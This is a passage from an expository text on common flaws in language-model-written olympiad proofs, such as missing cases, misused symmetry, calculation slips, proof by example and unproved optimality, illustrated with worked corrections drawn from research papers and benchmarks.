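and the right side is non-negative for x ≥ 2. AM-GM can still do the job if the writer first splits x into 3x/4 and x/4. Then x/4 + 1/x ≥ 1 and 3x/4 ≥ 3/2, and both become equalities at x = 2.

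Similar errors occur at endpoints. Guo and colleagues give the example of a proof in which √x is treated as differentiable on the interval from 0 to 1 without a check at x = 0, where the graph has a vertical tangent. They also describe a proof whose only cases are functions that are always positive, always zero or always negative, which omits functions that change sign, such as f(x) = x.

A missing case can make the whole answer wrong, as in a model solution from Mahdavi and colleagues. In the problem, n integers stand in a circle and their sum is not divisible by n. The task is to find every n for which any such circle has a starting point from which none of the running sums (of one number, two numbers, and so on up to n) is divisible by n. The model answered that only n = 2 works. It offered the numbers 0, x, −x, x, −x and so on, where x is not divisible by n, as a counterexample for every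 n ≥ 3. It asserted that these numbers add up to x, but they do so only when n is even, and when n is odd they add up to 0.

They do so only if n is even. If n is odd, the sum is 0, which the problem rules out. Mahdavi and colleagues classify this as a calculation mistake, though it could equally count as a forgotten parity case. The solution can't be repaired, because the correct answer is that all primes work, including odd ones.

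Their commentary does not mention that the counterexample can also fail for even n. For example, when n = 4 and x = 1, the numbers are 0, 1, −1, 1. Starting from the last number and wrapping around to the first, the running sums are 1, 1, 2, 1, and none is divisible by 4. The construction works for even n ≥ 4 if x = n/2, but the model allowed any x not divisible by n.

Whether a missing case makes a proof fail depends on how hard the case is to supply. The grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026), like the MathArena rules, classes the omission of an easily settled edge case as a lesser fault. The instructions in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) treat an omitted sign or parity case as a critical gap if the rest of the proof depends on it and a competent reader could not fill it in by standard methods. These rules are compatible, but graders must still decide what counts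 as easy.

### "Without loss of generality"

Writers use "without loss of generality" to reduce several cases to one. This is valid if renaming the variables turns each remaining case into the chosen one, so it fails when the problem has less symmetry than the writer assumes.

> Claim: a²b + b²c + c²a ≥ ab² + bc² + ca² for all real a, b, c. Without loss of generality, a ≥ b ≥ c. The left side minus the right side is (a − b)(b − c)(a − c), which is non-negative.

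The factorisation is correct, but the claim is false. For a = 0, b = 1, c = 2, the left side is 2 and the right side is 4. Replacing a, b, c with b, c, a leaves both sides unchanged, so the writer can assume that a is the largest. But swapping b and c exchanges the two sides, so the writer cannot also assume b ≥ c.

Sheng and colleagues give an example in which a model must find the smallest C such that x(x − y)(z − x) ≤ C for all x, y, z between 0 and 1. The model writes that it can assume y = z = 1 without loss of generality, which reduces the expression to −x(x − 1)². It correctly finds that this has a maximum of 0 and a minimum of −4/27. It then answers C = 4/27, although C would be 0 by its own calculation.

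Yet 4/27 is correct. The expression reaches it at x = 2/3, y = 0, z = 1, a case that the model had excluded. Swapping y and z leaves the expression unchanged, so a writer may assume y ≤ z, and that leads to a short proof:

> If the product is positive, x lies between y and z. Then x − y ≤ x and z − x ≤ 1 − x, so the product is at most x²(1 − x). By AM-GM, (x/2)(x/2)(1 − x) ≤ 1/27, so x²(1 − x) ≤ 4/27.

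The model that Sheng and colleagues used to look for logical gaps accepted the invalid solution. Its output described the derivatives and endpoints as correct, which is true once y = z = 1. In their commentary, the researchers identify the unjustified assumption but do not mention the lost minus sign.

### Slips in calculation

The made-up solution by Mahdavi and colleagues that arrives at xyz ≤ 4 squares 2 ≥ ∛(xyz) and mistakenly writes the square of ∛(xyz) as xyz. The squaring itself is valid because both sides are non-negative, and it gives 4 ≥ (xyz)^(2/3), which is equivalent to xyz ≤ 8.

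According to the commentary, squaring distorts the inequality. The commentary correctly calculates 2³ = 8, but in the next sentence it gives the figure 27, which is the bound for numbers that add up to 9. All nine authors seem to have missed this mistake. Someone reading an explanation of one error probably has little reason to recalculate the corrected number. The bound of 27 is also true, though far from the best possible, so no triple contradicts it.

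The appendix by Sheng and colleagues contains two more slips that its commentary misdescribes. In the first, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, tries to prove that a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3 ≥ 13/3 for the sides of a triangle with a + b + c = 3. It follows the valid proof as far as xyz ≤ (1/2)³, but then writes (1/2)³ as 1/6 instead of 1/8. The next line should therefore read

(4/3)(27/8 − 1/6) = 77/18,

which is just short of the 78/18 it needs. GPT-4o writes 79/18. The second slip hides the first, and the solution appears to prove more than the problem asked. It also contradicts itself, because it goes on to calculate that the expression equals 13/3 when a = b = c = 1, which is less than 79/18. The commentary mentions the 1/6 and says that it makes the final value too large. In fact it makes the value too small, and the excess comes from the second slip.

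The other solution is by GPT-4o mini, which had to compare

a/(4b² + bc + 4c²) + b/(4c² + ca + 4a²) + c/(4a² + ab + 4b²)

with 1/(a + b + c). For the triple 2, 1, 0 it finds 9/16, which is more than 1/3. For 0, 1, 2 it finds 5/16, which is less, and it concludes that neither side is always larger. Two such examples would indeed prove this. But the first expression does not change when the variables trade places, so both triples must give 9/16. The commentary locates the error in the term 1/16, which is correct. The wrong term is the last one, where the model has 2/8 instead of 2/4.

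Graders usually forgive small slips, but not always. Kong and colleagues class minor algebra and sign mistakes as recoverable errors that do not necessarily invalidate a proof. But under their scoring instructions, a proof counts as correct only if it has no errors, including recoverable ones. A slip that loses about one point out of seven under the MathArena rules can therefore put a proof in the "incorrect" group.

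### Decimals in place of exact values

Replacing √2 with 1.414 in a comparison is harmless if the rounding error is smaller than the difference between the numbers being compared. The true value is about 1.41421, so 1.414 is accurate enough to show that √2 < 1.5. But using 1.414 makes 239/169, which is about 1.41420, look larger than √2 when it is smaller. Squaring shows this exactly, since 239² = 57,121 is less than 2 · 169² = 57,122.

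Later operations can also magnify a small error. Suppose a proof depends on whether 1/(√2 − 1.4) is more than 71. Rounding √2 to 1.414, an error of about 0.0002, gives 1/0.014, or about 71.4, so the fraction appears to be large enough. But multiplying top and bottom by √2 + 1.4 turns the fraction into 25√2 + 35, which is about 70.4, so the rounded calculation was off by about 1.

Sheng and colleagues tell their checking model to reject any solution that calculates with approximate values, but to allow comparisons such as 1.414 with 1.5. In one of their examples, the solution divides by decimal approximations of cosines in a triangle with angles 89°, 45.5° and 45.5°, and finds that a sum is about 114.7 and therefore greater than 114. The sum is actually about 114.63, so the conclusion is correct, and it is easy to prove exactly. Two of the three terms equal 1/cos 89°, and cos 89° = sin 1°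 < π/180, so these two terms alone exceed 360/π, which is more than 114. The rule is a sensible precaution because models rarely state how large their rounding errors could be, but whether a decimal is safe depends on the size of its error compared with the margin.

### What an algebra program can catch

A computer algebra system, which manipulates formulas exactly, immediately detects false equations between specific numbers, such as (1/2)³ = 1/6. It can also catch most sign errors in routine algebra by expanding two polynomials and checking whether they are identical.

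A program that checks algebra must be given the domain when a step depends on a condition. SymPy, a widely used Python library for symbolic algebra, replaces √(x²) with x only if the user declares that x is, say, positive. Likewise, the minimum of x + 1/x is 2 for positive x and 5/2 for x ≥ 2, so a program given only the formula cannot determine which answer is right. A missing parity case or an invalid "without loss of generality" is even harder to detect, because every equation in the solution may be correct.

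The program can also check only what it is given. Sheng and colleagues have a model pick out the numerical equations in a solution and write Python code to test them. Their instructions exclude inequalities and anything with variables, so the program would never check the step from 2 ≥ ∛(xyz) to 4 ≥ xyz. They also suggest a tolerance of 0.01, under which 27/70 would pass as equal to 7/18.

The model can also miscopy or overlook an equation. One solution contains the line 3 + 27/27 + 2/3 = 4, where the sum is really 14/3. The accompanying test code omits the 2/3 and calculates 3 + 27/27 = 4, so the false line passes. In another solution, the model extracts only one of the seven equations it should have found, and misses 0.4 + 0.0294 + 1.6 = 3.1294, whose right side is too large by 1.1.

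## Examples offered in place of a general argument

A solution can contain only correct calculations and still fail to prove a general claim, because the calculations cover only cases that the writer picked. A *toy case* is a specific, usually simple, choice of values tried in place of a general argument. Sheng and colleagues have a separate checker for toy cases in inequality proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues call the error "Proof by Example" and illustrate it with the claim that 3²ⁿ − 1 is divisible by 8 for every n ≥ 1. Their made-up solution consists of the values for n = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 80 and 728, followed by a statement that the claim is proved.

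The claim is true, but the solution gives no reason why the next number should also be divisible by 8. One line would do it:

3²⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ − 1 = 9(3²ⁿ − 1) + 8.

If 8 divides 3²ⁿ − 1, it divides both terms on the right, so it divides the next number too. With this line, the proof needs only the case n = 1, and the other two calculations are unnecessary.

### Where the example becomes a general claim

The invalid step is often a single short sentence beginning with "hence" or "so". Guo and colleagues list the error as "Over Generalization" and give the example of checking n = 1, 3 and 5 and then declaring a claim true for all positive integers. Here is a claim for which that goes wrong:

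> For n = 1, 3 and 5, the number 2ⁿ + 1 is 3, 9 and 33. Hence 2ⁿ + 1 is divisible by 3 for every positive integer n.

The second sentence is false at n = 2, where the number is 5. The claim holds for every odd n, and the three test values were all odd.

Testing only the extreme values looks more systematic:

> Let x, y and z lie between 0 and 1. At the extremes, each of x(1 − x), y(1 − y) and z(1 − z) is 0. So their sum is never more than 0.

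The sum is largest when the variables are in the middle of their ranges, where x = y = z = 1/2 gives 3/4. The "so" relies on the sum being largest at the ends.

A numerical search covers many more cases, but it has the same gap:

> A computer search finds no positive integer n up to one billion for which 991n² + 1 is a perfect square. So no such n exists.

There are infinitely many such n, and the smallest has 29 digits. The reader of a written solution also has to trust that somebody ran the search.

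In the remaining form, the writer extends a pattern from small cases, using a phrase such as "continuing in this way, we get". This is harder to resist because the writer has found a formula that fits every case checked so far.

### The circle that stops doubling

If chords join every pair of n points on a circle, and no three chords meet at one point inside it, they cut the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for n = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

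> The number of regions doubles with each new point. So n points give 2ⁿ⁻¹ regions.

The first sentence describes five cases as if it described all of them. With six points there are 31 regions, not 32.

To see why, draw the chords one at a time. Each new chord adds one region, plus one more for every earlier chord that it crosses, so the number of regions is 1 plus the number of chords plus the number of crossings. There are n(n−1)/2 chords. Any four of the points produce exactly one crossing, between the diagonals of the quadrilateral they form, so the total is

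1 + n(n−1)/2 + n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

For n = 6, the formula gives 1 + 15 + 15 = 31. It agrees with 2ⁿ⁻¹ up to n = 5 and is smaller from then on. At n = 20 it gives 5,036, while doubling would give 524,288. Another spot check might not have helped much, because ten points give 256 regions, which is also a power of two, though the doubling rule predicts 512.

### Two patterns extended by models

Mahdavi and colleagues print a complete solution in which a language model offers examples in place of a general argument. The problem concerns a labyrinth of n infinitely long straight walls, no two of them parallel and no three through the same point. Merlin paints one side of each wall red and the other blue. Wherever two walls cross, a door connects the two opposite corners in which a red side meets a blue side. Morgana then places knights, who can walk through doors but not through walls. Let k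 be the largest number of knights she can be sure of placing so that no two can ever meet, however Merlin paints the walls. The task is to find all possible values of k for each n.

For one, two and three walls, the model counts 2, 4 and 7 regions and 0, 1 and 3 doors, and states that k is 2, 3 and 4. Under the heading "Generalizing the Pattern", it then concludes from "the small cases" that k = n + 1 for every n. It says this "stems from the combinatorial structure of the labyrinth" but does not describe that structure.

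The answer is correct, but a proof has to show that Morgana can place n + 1 knights for every painting, and that some painting stops her from placing more. The model shows neither, although its counts suggest a way to prove the first part, since the number of regions minus the number of doors is 2, 3 and 4.

> The m-th wall crosses the m − 1 earlier walls and so adds m regions. The n walls make 1 + n + n(n−1)/2 regions and n(n−1)/2 doors, one per crossing. Each door joins at most two separate groups of regions into one, so at least n + 1 groups remain. Morgana puts a knight in each. Merlin turns the plane so that no wall is horizontal, then paints every left side red and every right side blue. Each door then leads from the region just below a crossing to the region just above it. The crossing is the highest point of the lower region and the lowest point of the upper one, so no region has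 more than one door up or one door down. The doors therefore form no loops, each of them joins two groups, and exactly n + 1 groups remain.

The model's solution is incomplete even for n = 3, because it does not compare different paintings. Three walls enclose a triangle. If Merlin paints all three of its inner sides red, the doors connect the three regions across its sides into one group. That leaves five groups in total, so Morgana could place five knights. The value k = 4 is correct only because Merlin has a better painting. Part of the question is whether k depends on how the walls are arranged. The small cases can't show this, since three such walls always form a triangle.

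The other case comes from *QED-Nano*, a paper about a small proof-writing model of the same name. Its human evaluator also graded Qwen3-4B-Think, a small general reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One problem asks for every polynomial P with leading coefficient 1 such that

P(x) + P(1/x) = (P(x + 1/x) + P(x − 1/x))/2 for all non-zero real x.

Qwen correctly shows that P is even (P(−x) = P(x)). According to the evaluator, it then tests small examples and extrapolates informally to the full answer. The evaluator does not list the examples. The answer was right, but the solution received 1 point out of 7 because it gave no general argument about the coefficients.

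Small degrees do suggest the answer. In degree 2 the only solution is x², in degree 4 the solutions are x⁴ + ax² + 6 for any real a, and in degree 6 there are none. To rule out all the higher degrees at once, it is enough to look at one coefficient:

> Let P have degree 2m with m ≥ 3. On the right, averaging (x + 1/x)²ᵐ and (x − 1/x)²ᵐ gives a term m(2m−1)x²ᵐ⁻⁴. Apart from this term, the coefficient of x²ᵐ⁻⁴ on both sides is the one in P. So m(2m−1) would have to be 0, which is impossible.

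The condition m ≥ 3 matters because for m = 2 the power x²ᵐ⁻⁴ is a constant, and P(1/x) also contributes to the constant term. The model QED-Nano used the same general method but overlooked this and missed some of the solutions. Its proof still received 4 points, more than the proof with the correct answer. This ranking is right under proof grading, because more of QED-Nano's argument was sound.

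### One polynomial, one coefficient, one triangle

Some toy cases consist of an object less general than the problem requires, rather than a series of worked numerical examples. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) graded solutions to the 2025 USAMO and found that models frequently extended patterns from small cases without proof. Two of their examples, both from models of early 2025, concern the second problem. In that problem, a polynomial P of degree n has real coefficients, no repeated roots and a non-zero constant term. For some k < n, every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one coefficient equal to 0. The task is to prove that P has a non-real root.

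Google's Flash-Thinking starts validly by assuming, for contradiction, that all the roots of P(x) are real. Then it writes "let us choose specific real roots for P(x)" and takes 1, 2, …, n. The divisor (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − k) has no zero coefficient, because all its roots are positive, and this contradicts the condition in the problem. The model concludes that P must have a non-real root. But P is given in the problem, so the model may not choose its roots. The contradiction rules out only this one set of real roots.

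The argument still works if some k of the roots have the same sign, because the product of the corresponding factors then has no zero coefficient, for the same reason. That leaves polynomials such as (x² − 1)(x² − 4) with k = 3, which has only two roots of each sign. Here the divisor (x² − 1)(x − 2) = x³ − 2x² − x + 2 happens to have no zero coefficient, but a proof must find such a divisor for every mixture of signs, which is the difficult part of the problem.

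Anthropic's Claude 3.7 keeps the roots general, but it wrongly extends a result about one coefficient to all of them. After choosing k − 1 roots, it has at least two candidates for the last one. It correctly shows that if two candidates make the *same* coefficient zero, then one coefficient of the smaller product, formed from the first k − 1 roots, must also be zero. It then writes that, "Continuing this logic", all those coefficients would be zero, which is impossible, so one of the candidates must work.

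The candidates can fail at different coefficients, however. Take k = 3 and the roots 1, 2, −3 and −2/3, and choose 1 and 2 first. Then

(x − 1)(x − 2)(x + 3) = x³ − 7x + 6

has no x² term, and

(x − 1)(x − 2)(x + 2/3) = x³ − (7/3)x² + 4/3

has no x term. Neither candidate works, so the model's claim is false. The theorem itself survives, because the roots 1, −3 and −2/3 give x³ + (8/3)x² − (5/3)x − 2.

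In geometry, the example is usually a special figure. One problem in *QED-Nano* is to prove that a certain quadrilateral is a rhombus for any triangle. Qwen3-4B-Think assumed that the triangle was isosceles, and QED-Nano's calculation worked only if one angle was 60°. Both solutions scored 0. Special figures are poor evidence because they have properties that other figures lack. In an isosceles triangle, for instance, the altitude, median and angle bisector from the apex lie on the same line.

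Mahdavi and colleagues found proof by example less common in geometry than in algebra, combinatorics and number theory. They attribute this to the form of the problems in those three fields, which often ask for a statement about every member of some set, so a model can easily try a few. The error was also more common in problems with a final answer. That makes sense, since a few cases are often enough to guess a formula but do not obviously help when the problem already states the conclusion.

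### The same habit in students

Students offered examples as proof long before language models did. In *Toward Comprehensive Perspectives on the Learning and Teaching of Proof*, Harel and Sowder describe their 1998 classification of proof schemes, which they based on seven teaching experiments with 169 mathematics and engineering majors. A proof scheme is whatever a person uses to remove their own doubts about a statement and to try to remove other people's. In an *empirical* proof scheme, the person relies on evidence from examples, sometimes only one, or from perception.

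One example is a student's attempt to prove that the logarithm of a product a₁a₂…aₙ is the sum of the logarithms, for every n. The student calculates log(4 · 3 · 7) and log 4 + log 3 + log 7 and gets 1.924 both times. The student then does the same with 4, 3 and 6, and writes "Since these work, then" followed by the general formula. Both tests use three factors, so they do not vary n, and they compare values only to three decimal places.

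When Harel and Sowder questioned students who answered like this, they found that the examples really had convinced them. The same fault in a model's written argument is not enough to infer the same conviction, because a model may produce it for other reasons, such as having found an answer but no proof.

### When checking cases is a proof

A single case can refute a general claim. In the fifth problem of the 2025 USAMO, each entry in row n of Pascal's triangle is raised to the power k, and the sum of the results is divided by n + 1. The task is to find every positive integer k for which this gives an integer for all positive n. For n = 2, the row is 1, 2, 1, so the result is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3. This is not an integer when k is odd, so the case n = 2 rules out every odd k.

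But a counterexample has to be correct. Petrov and colleagues print a solution in which DeepSeek-R1 tests k = 4, gets integers for n up to 6, and then rejects k = 4 because it calculates the sum for n = 7 as 1,894,391, which is not divisible by 8. The true sum is 3,395,016, which is divisible by 8, and k = 4 satisfies the condition, as every even k does. A parity check would have exposed the mistake without redoing the calculation. Row 7 of Pascal's triangle is 1, 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7, 1, so every term occurs twice and the sum must be even, but 1,894,391 is odd.

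Testing an expected equality case can show that a method is too weak, but passing the test does not prove the bound. In the problem with x + y + z = 6, every step in a chain of inequalities proving xyz ≤ 8 must become an equality at x = y = z = 2. If any step is strict there, the chain can't end in 8.

To prove a general claim by checking cases, the writer must show that the cases cover everything. Consider the claim that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every integer n. For n = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the values are 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120. These six checks prove the claim once the writer adds that replacing n by n + 6 changes n³ − n by a multiple of 6, because the value for any integer then has the same remainder when divided by 6 as one of the six values checked.

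A proof can cover every value of one variable but forget to do the same for another. A training problem in *QED-Nano* fixes a positive integer c and defines a sequence by a₁ = 1 and aₙ₊₁ = d(aₙ) + c, where d(m) is the number of divisors of m. The task is to prove that the sequence eventually repeats. For c = 2 it runs 1, 3, 4, 5, 4, 5, … Each term determines the next, so the second 4 proves that this sequence repeats forever. But the marking scheme gives no credit for proofs that treat only specific values of c. A general proof can use the bound d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1, which holds because every divisor of m other than m itself is at most m/2. The sequence starts at 1, and if a term is at most 2c + 2, the next is at most (c + 1) + 1 + c = 2c + 2, so no term exceeds 2c + 2. The terms therefore take only finitely many values, so one must recur, and the sequence repeats from there.

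Extreme values are enough if the expression is linear in each variable separately. Let x, y and z lie between 0 and 1, and consider

x(1 − y) + y(1 − z) + z(1 − x) ≤ 1.

With y and z fixed, the left side is linear in x, so it is largest at x = 0 or x = 1. The same holds for y and z, which leaves eight combinations of 0 and 1. The left side is 0 if all three variables are equal and 1 in the other six cases. The earlier sum of x(1 − x), y(1 − y) and z(1 − z) contains squares, so this reasoning does not apply there.

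A numerical search over an interval becomes a proof if the writer bounds how much the function can change between test points. For example, let f(x) = x³ − x + 1 for x between 0 and 1. Its values at 0, 1/2 and 1 are 1, 0.625 and 1. The slope, 3x² − 1, lies between −1 and 2, so over a distance of 1/4 the function can change by at most 1/2. Every x in the interval is within 1/4 of a test point, so f(x) is at least 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125, which proves that f is positive on the whole interval.

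For polynomial identities, the number of checks depends on the degree. Two polynomials in one variable of degree at most n are identical if they agree at n + 1 different points. Otherwise their difference would be a non-zero polynomial of degree at most n with n + 1 roots, which is impossible. To prove that

(x + 1)³ − (x − 1)³ = 6x² + 2,

it is therefore enough to check four points, since neither side has degree above 3. At x = −1, 0, 1 and 2 both sides are 8, 2, 8 and 26. The rule does not extend to inequalities: x² ≥ x holds at every integer but fails at 1/2. With two variables, a row of points is not enough either, because xy is 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and so on without being 0 everywhere.

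In the circle problem, five examples are enough to find the formula if the writer has already proved that the number of regions is a polynomial in n of degree at most 4. The values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 then determine the polynomial, and its next value is 31. They do not prove the doubling rule, because 2ⁿ⁻¹ is not a polynomial in n.

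## Attaining a value without proving it is the best or the only one

A single example can prove that an expression reaches a certain value, but it cannot prove a general claim, such as that no larger value is possible. A "find the maximum" problem requires proving both, and some solutions written by language models stop after the example.

### The two halves of a maximum

A number M is the maximum of a set S of real numbers if two conditions hold:

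- M belongs to S (attainment);
- no member of S is greater than M (the bound).

In the problem with x + y + z = 6, S is the set of all products xyz, and only 8 meets both conditions. A set cannot have two different maxima, because each would have to be at most the other.

Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, uses the same two conditions. Without the type declarations, the definitions in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Order.Bounds.Defs* are:

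```
upperBounds s  :=  { x | ∀ a, a ∈ s → a ≤ x }
IsGreatest s a :=  a ∈ s ∧ a ∈ upperBounds s
```

The sign ∧ means "and", so a proof of `IsGreatest s 8` for the xyz problem has two parts: a check that the triple (2, 2, 2) is admissible and has product 8, and the AM-GM argument for the bound. Lean rejects the proof if either part is missing. But if someone translates "find the maximum" as "xyz ≤ 8 for every triple", the formal statement omits attainment, and Lean will accept a proof of the bound alone.

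Some sets have no maximum. For example, the numbers below 1 have a least upper bound of 1, but 1 is not in the set. A similar situation arises in "best constant" problems, which ask for the largest C such that an expression is always at least C. The largest C with 1 + 1/x ≥ C for all x > 0 is 1, although 1 + 1/x never equals 1. To prove that no larger C works, the writer has to show that the expression gets arbitrarily close to 1.

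One of the reference solutions that Sheng and colleagues print omits this half. The problem asks for the largest C such that, for all real a, b, c,

√(a² + (1−b)²) + √(b² + (1−c)²) + √(c² + (1−a)²) > C.

The solution only proves that the sum is at least 3√2/2. The sum equals this value at a = b = c = 1/2, where each root is √2/2, so the strict inequality fails for C = 3√2/2. The constants that satisfy it are exactly the numbers below 3√2/2, and there is no largest one. The problem should have used ≥ instead of >, and looking for the equality case would have revealed the mistake.

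### An attained value that is not the maximum

Let a, b, c be non-negative with a + b + c = 3.

> At a = b = c = 1, a²b + b²c + c²a = 3. So the maximum is 3.

The first sentence is true, but (2, 1, 0) gives 4. Trying values close to 1 would not have helped much, since (1.1, 1, 0.9) gives 3.001. If a = 1 + u, b = 1 + v and c = 1 + w, the expression equals 3 + u²v + v²w + w²u, so changing the variables by one tenth affects only the third decimal place.

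The maximum is 4, and the missing half takes a few lines:

> Cycling the variables leaves the expression unchanged, so let b be the middle value. Then c(b−a)(b−c) ≤ 0, which expands to b²c + c²a ≤ abc + bc². The expression is therefore at most a²b + abc + bc², which is at most b(a+c)². The numbers b, (a+c)/2 and (a+c)/2 add up to 3, so by AM-GM their product b(a+c)²/4 is at most 1. Hence the expression is at most 4.

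### Constructions without a proof of optimality

In combinatorics, the example is often a construction. The last problem of the 2025 IMO is to find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column is left uncovered.

*ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 olympiad combinatorics problems, includes an attempt by Alibaba's model Qwen3.6-35B. The attempt leaves the diagonal of an n × n grid uncovered, then covers the squares above the diagonal in each column with one vertical tile and the squares below it in each row with one horizontal tile. This takes 2n − 2 tiles, or 4,048 for n = 2025. The construction is correct. To justify that it is optimal, the model cites an "analysis of small cases n=1,2,3,4" and asserts that any other arrangement of the uncovered squares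 would break up the remaining space.

The true minimum is 2,112. The pattern already fails at n = 4, a case the model lists as checked. Here each letter marks a tile and each dot an uncovered square:

```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

This uses five tiles, while 2n − 2 is 6.

The model's tiling uses as few tiles as possible when the uncovered squares are the ones on the diagonal. Two squares just above the diagonal cannot share a tile, because a rectangle containing both would also contain a diagonal square. The same is true of two squares just below the diagonal, and of one square from each side. There are n − 1 such squares on each side, so at least 2n − 2 tiles are necessary. But the problem lets the solver choose which squares to leave uncovered, and the model gives no valid argument about the other choices.

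The five-tile pattern extends to larger grids. If n = m², then (m−1)² square tiles of side m and 4(m−1) narrower tiles along the edges are enough, for a total of n + 2m − 3 tiles. This total is 5 for m = 2 and 2,112 for m = 45.

Proving that 2,111 tiles are too few is much harder. *Vibe Reasoning* (2025), a case study of this one problem, points out that the proof needs the Erdős–Szekeres theorem. The column numbers of the uncovered squares, read from the top row down, form a sequence. Let p be the length of its longest increasing subsequence and q the length of its longest decreasing one. The theorem gives pq ≥ n, so p + q is at least 2√n, which is 90 here. The last and hardest step is to show that every tiling has at least n + p + q − 3 tiles. For the diagonal, p = 2025 and q = 1, so this bound is again 4,048.

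A solution may include arguments both that a value can be attained and that it is the best possible, but only one of them may be valid. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) includes another model solution to this problem. The solution's summary lists a "Construction" with 2n − 2 tiles and a "Lower bound" of 2n − 2, and it also concludes that the answer is 4,048. Since 2,112 tiles are enough, the argument for the lower bound must be invalid.

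*STAR-PólyaMath* (2026) describes a system of several model agents that used a construction to rule out a false bound. A script confirmed that the construction's 2,112 rectangles covered 4,098,600 squares and left 2,025 uncovered. This refuted an earlier plan to prove a lower bound of 2,700 rectangles, so the next plan came with an instruction not to attempt any bound above 2,112. The system then proved a lower bound of 2,112 for every arrangement of uncovered squares.

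A false bound is especially convincing when it matches the example. In Problem 4 of the 2020 USAMO, the task is to find the largest possible number of links among 100 different pairs (aᵢ, bᵢ) of non-negative integers, where two pairs are *linked* if |aᵢbⱼ − aⱼbᵢ| = 1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose (1, 0), (1, 1), …, (1, 99), where each pair is linked to the next, giving 99 links. For the upper bound, it asserted that links never form a closed loop, so 100 pairs can have at most 99 links. This matches the example, but the assertion is false because (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are all linked to one another, forming a closed loop.

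A single change to the model's own example gives the correct answer. Replace (1, 99) with (0, 1), which has a link to each of the other 99 pairs. Together with the 98 links that remain, this makes 197. The bound has a short proof:

> Take the chosen pair (a, b) with the largest sum. A pair (x, y) linked to it satisfies ay − bx = 1 or ay − bx = −1. The integer solutions of each equation differ by multiples of (a, b), so each equation has at most one solution whose sum lies between 1 and a + b. So (a, b) has at most two links. Remove it and repeat until two pairs remain, with at most one link between them. The total is at most 2 · 98 + 1 = 197.

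The solution by DeepSeek-V4-Pro received 1 point out of 7, for a correct observation about common factors.

### A bound that nothing attains

The reverse omission is a correct bound that no admissible case reaches.

> For x > 0, AM-GM gives 1 + x ≥ 2√x and 1 + 4/x ≥ 4/√x. Multiplying these gives (1 + x)(1 + 4/x) ≥ 8, so the minimum is 8.

Everything before the last sentence is correct. But the first inequality becomes an equality only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 4, so the product is never 8. At both of those points it is 10. Expanding first avoids the problem:

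(1 + x)(1 + 4/x) = 5 + x + 4/x ≥ 5 + 4 = 9,

with equality at x = 2. The minimum is 9. When a proof combines several inequalities, its bound is the minimum only if some single point turns all of them into equalities.

In the sixth problem of the 2022 IMO, the solver writes the numbers from 1 to n² in an n × n grid so that the number of *uphill paths* is as small as possible. An uphill path starts at a cell whose number is smaller than those of all its neighbours, and each further step goes to an adjacent cell with a larger number. The starting cell alone also counts as a path. The minimum is 2n(n−1) + 1, and the main difficulty is finding a grid that attains it.

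GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, proved the bound correctly. The grid has 2n(n−1) pairs of adjacent cells. Each pair is the last step of at least one path, because from the smaller cell one can keep moving to a smaller neighbor until reaching a starting cell. The cell containing 1 is also a path by itself, so there are at least 2n(n−1) + 1 paths.

To attain the bound, each pair must be the last step of exactly one path. GPT-5.5 reduced this to deleting cells so that no two deleted cells are adjacent and the remaining cells form a tree, meaning they are connected and contain no loop. It then asserted that a "standard zig-zag deletion pattern" does this for every n, by deleting one cell from each 2 × 2 square "in such a way that" the conditions hold, which is what it had to prove. In a 3 × 3 grid, deleting the centre removes one cell from every 2 × 2 square but leaves a ring of eight cells. Deleting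 the middle cells of the left and right columns does work, but a proof needs a pattern for every n.

The model that graded this proof gave it 6 out of 7. Zhang and colleagues also ask for an explicit construction on half of their problems and check it with a program. The program did not accept GPT-5.5's construction, and the combined score fell to 1. Although a program can reject a good idea because of its format, the written argument here has the same gap. The lower mark seems fairer, since the marking guidelines award 1 point for the bound as partial progress.

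*Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* (2025) suggests that attaining a value is usually easier than proving that no better one exists, since a program can find a high score by simulation. This holds for the tiling problem but not for the problem about uphill paths.

Another case is the third problem of the 2025 IMO. It concerns functions f from the positive integers to themselves such that f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b, and asks for the smallest c with f(n) ≤ cn for every such f and every n. The function with f(n) = 1 for odd n, f(4) = 16, and f(n) = 2 for all other even n shows that c is at least 4. According to the human evaluation in *QED-Nano*, the model of that name gave a correct example for c = 4 but did not verify it, and gave no valid bound. It received 1 point out of 7. A correct half also earned 1 point in the earlier problem, where that half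 was the bound.

Models that are equally good at finding constructions can differ in how well they write proofs. On the 50 ComBench problems that require an explicit construction, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 each produced a valid one in 75% of attempts. On the other 50, which ask only for a proof, GPT-5.5 averaged 62.4% of the marks and Kimi-K2.6 averaged 43.5%.

### One solution is not all solutions

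In a "find all" problem, checking the listed objects proves only existence. The other half is to rule out everything else, which for a single solution means proving uniqueness. Skipping it can easily lead to a wrong answer:

> Find all functions f on the real numbers with f(x)² = x² for every x. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = −x satisfy the equation. So these are the solutions.

The function f(x) = |x| also satisfies it, as does any other function that picks one of the two signs separately at each x.

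The opening figure of the paper by Mahdavi and colleagues shows a model asked for all real functions with

f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y) for all real x and y.

The model tests "simple forms", notes that f(x) = kx works, and offers it as "a suitable solution". The answer is complete, but the model has shown only existence. Here is the other half:

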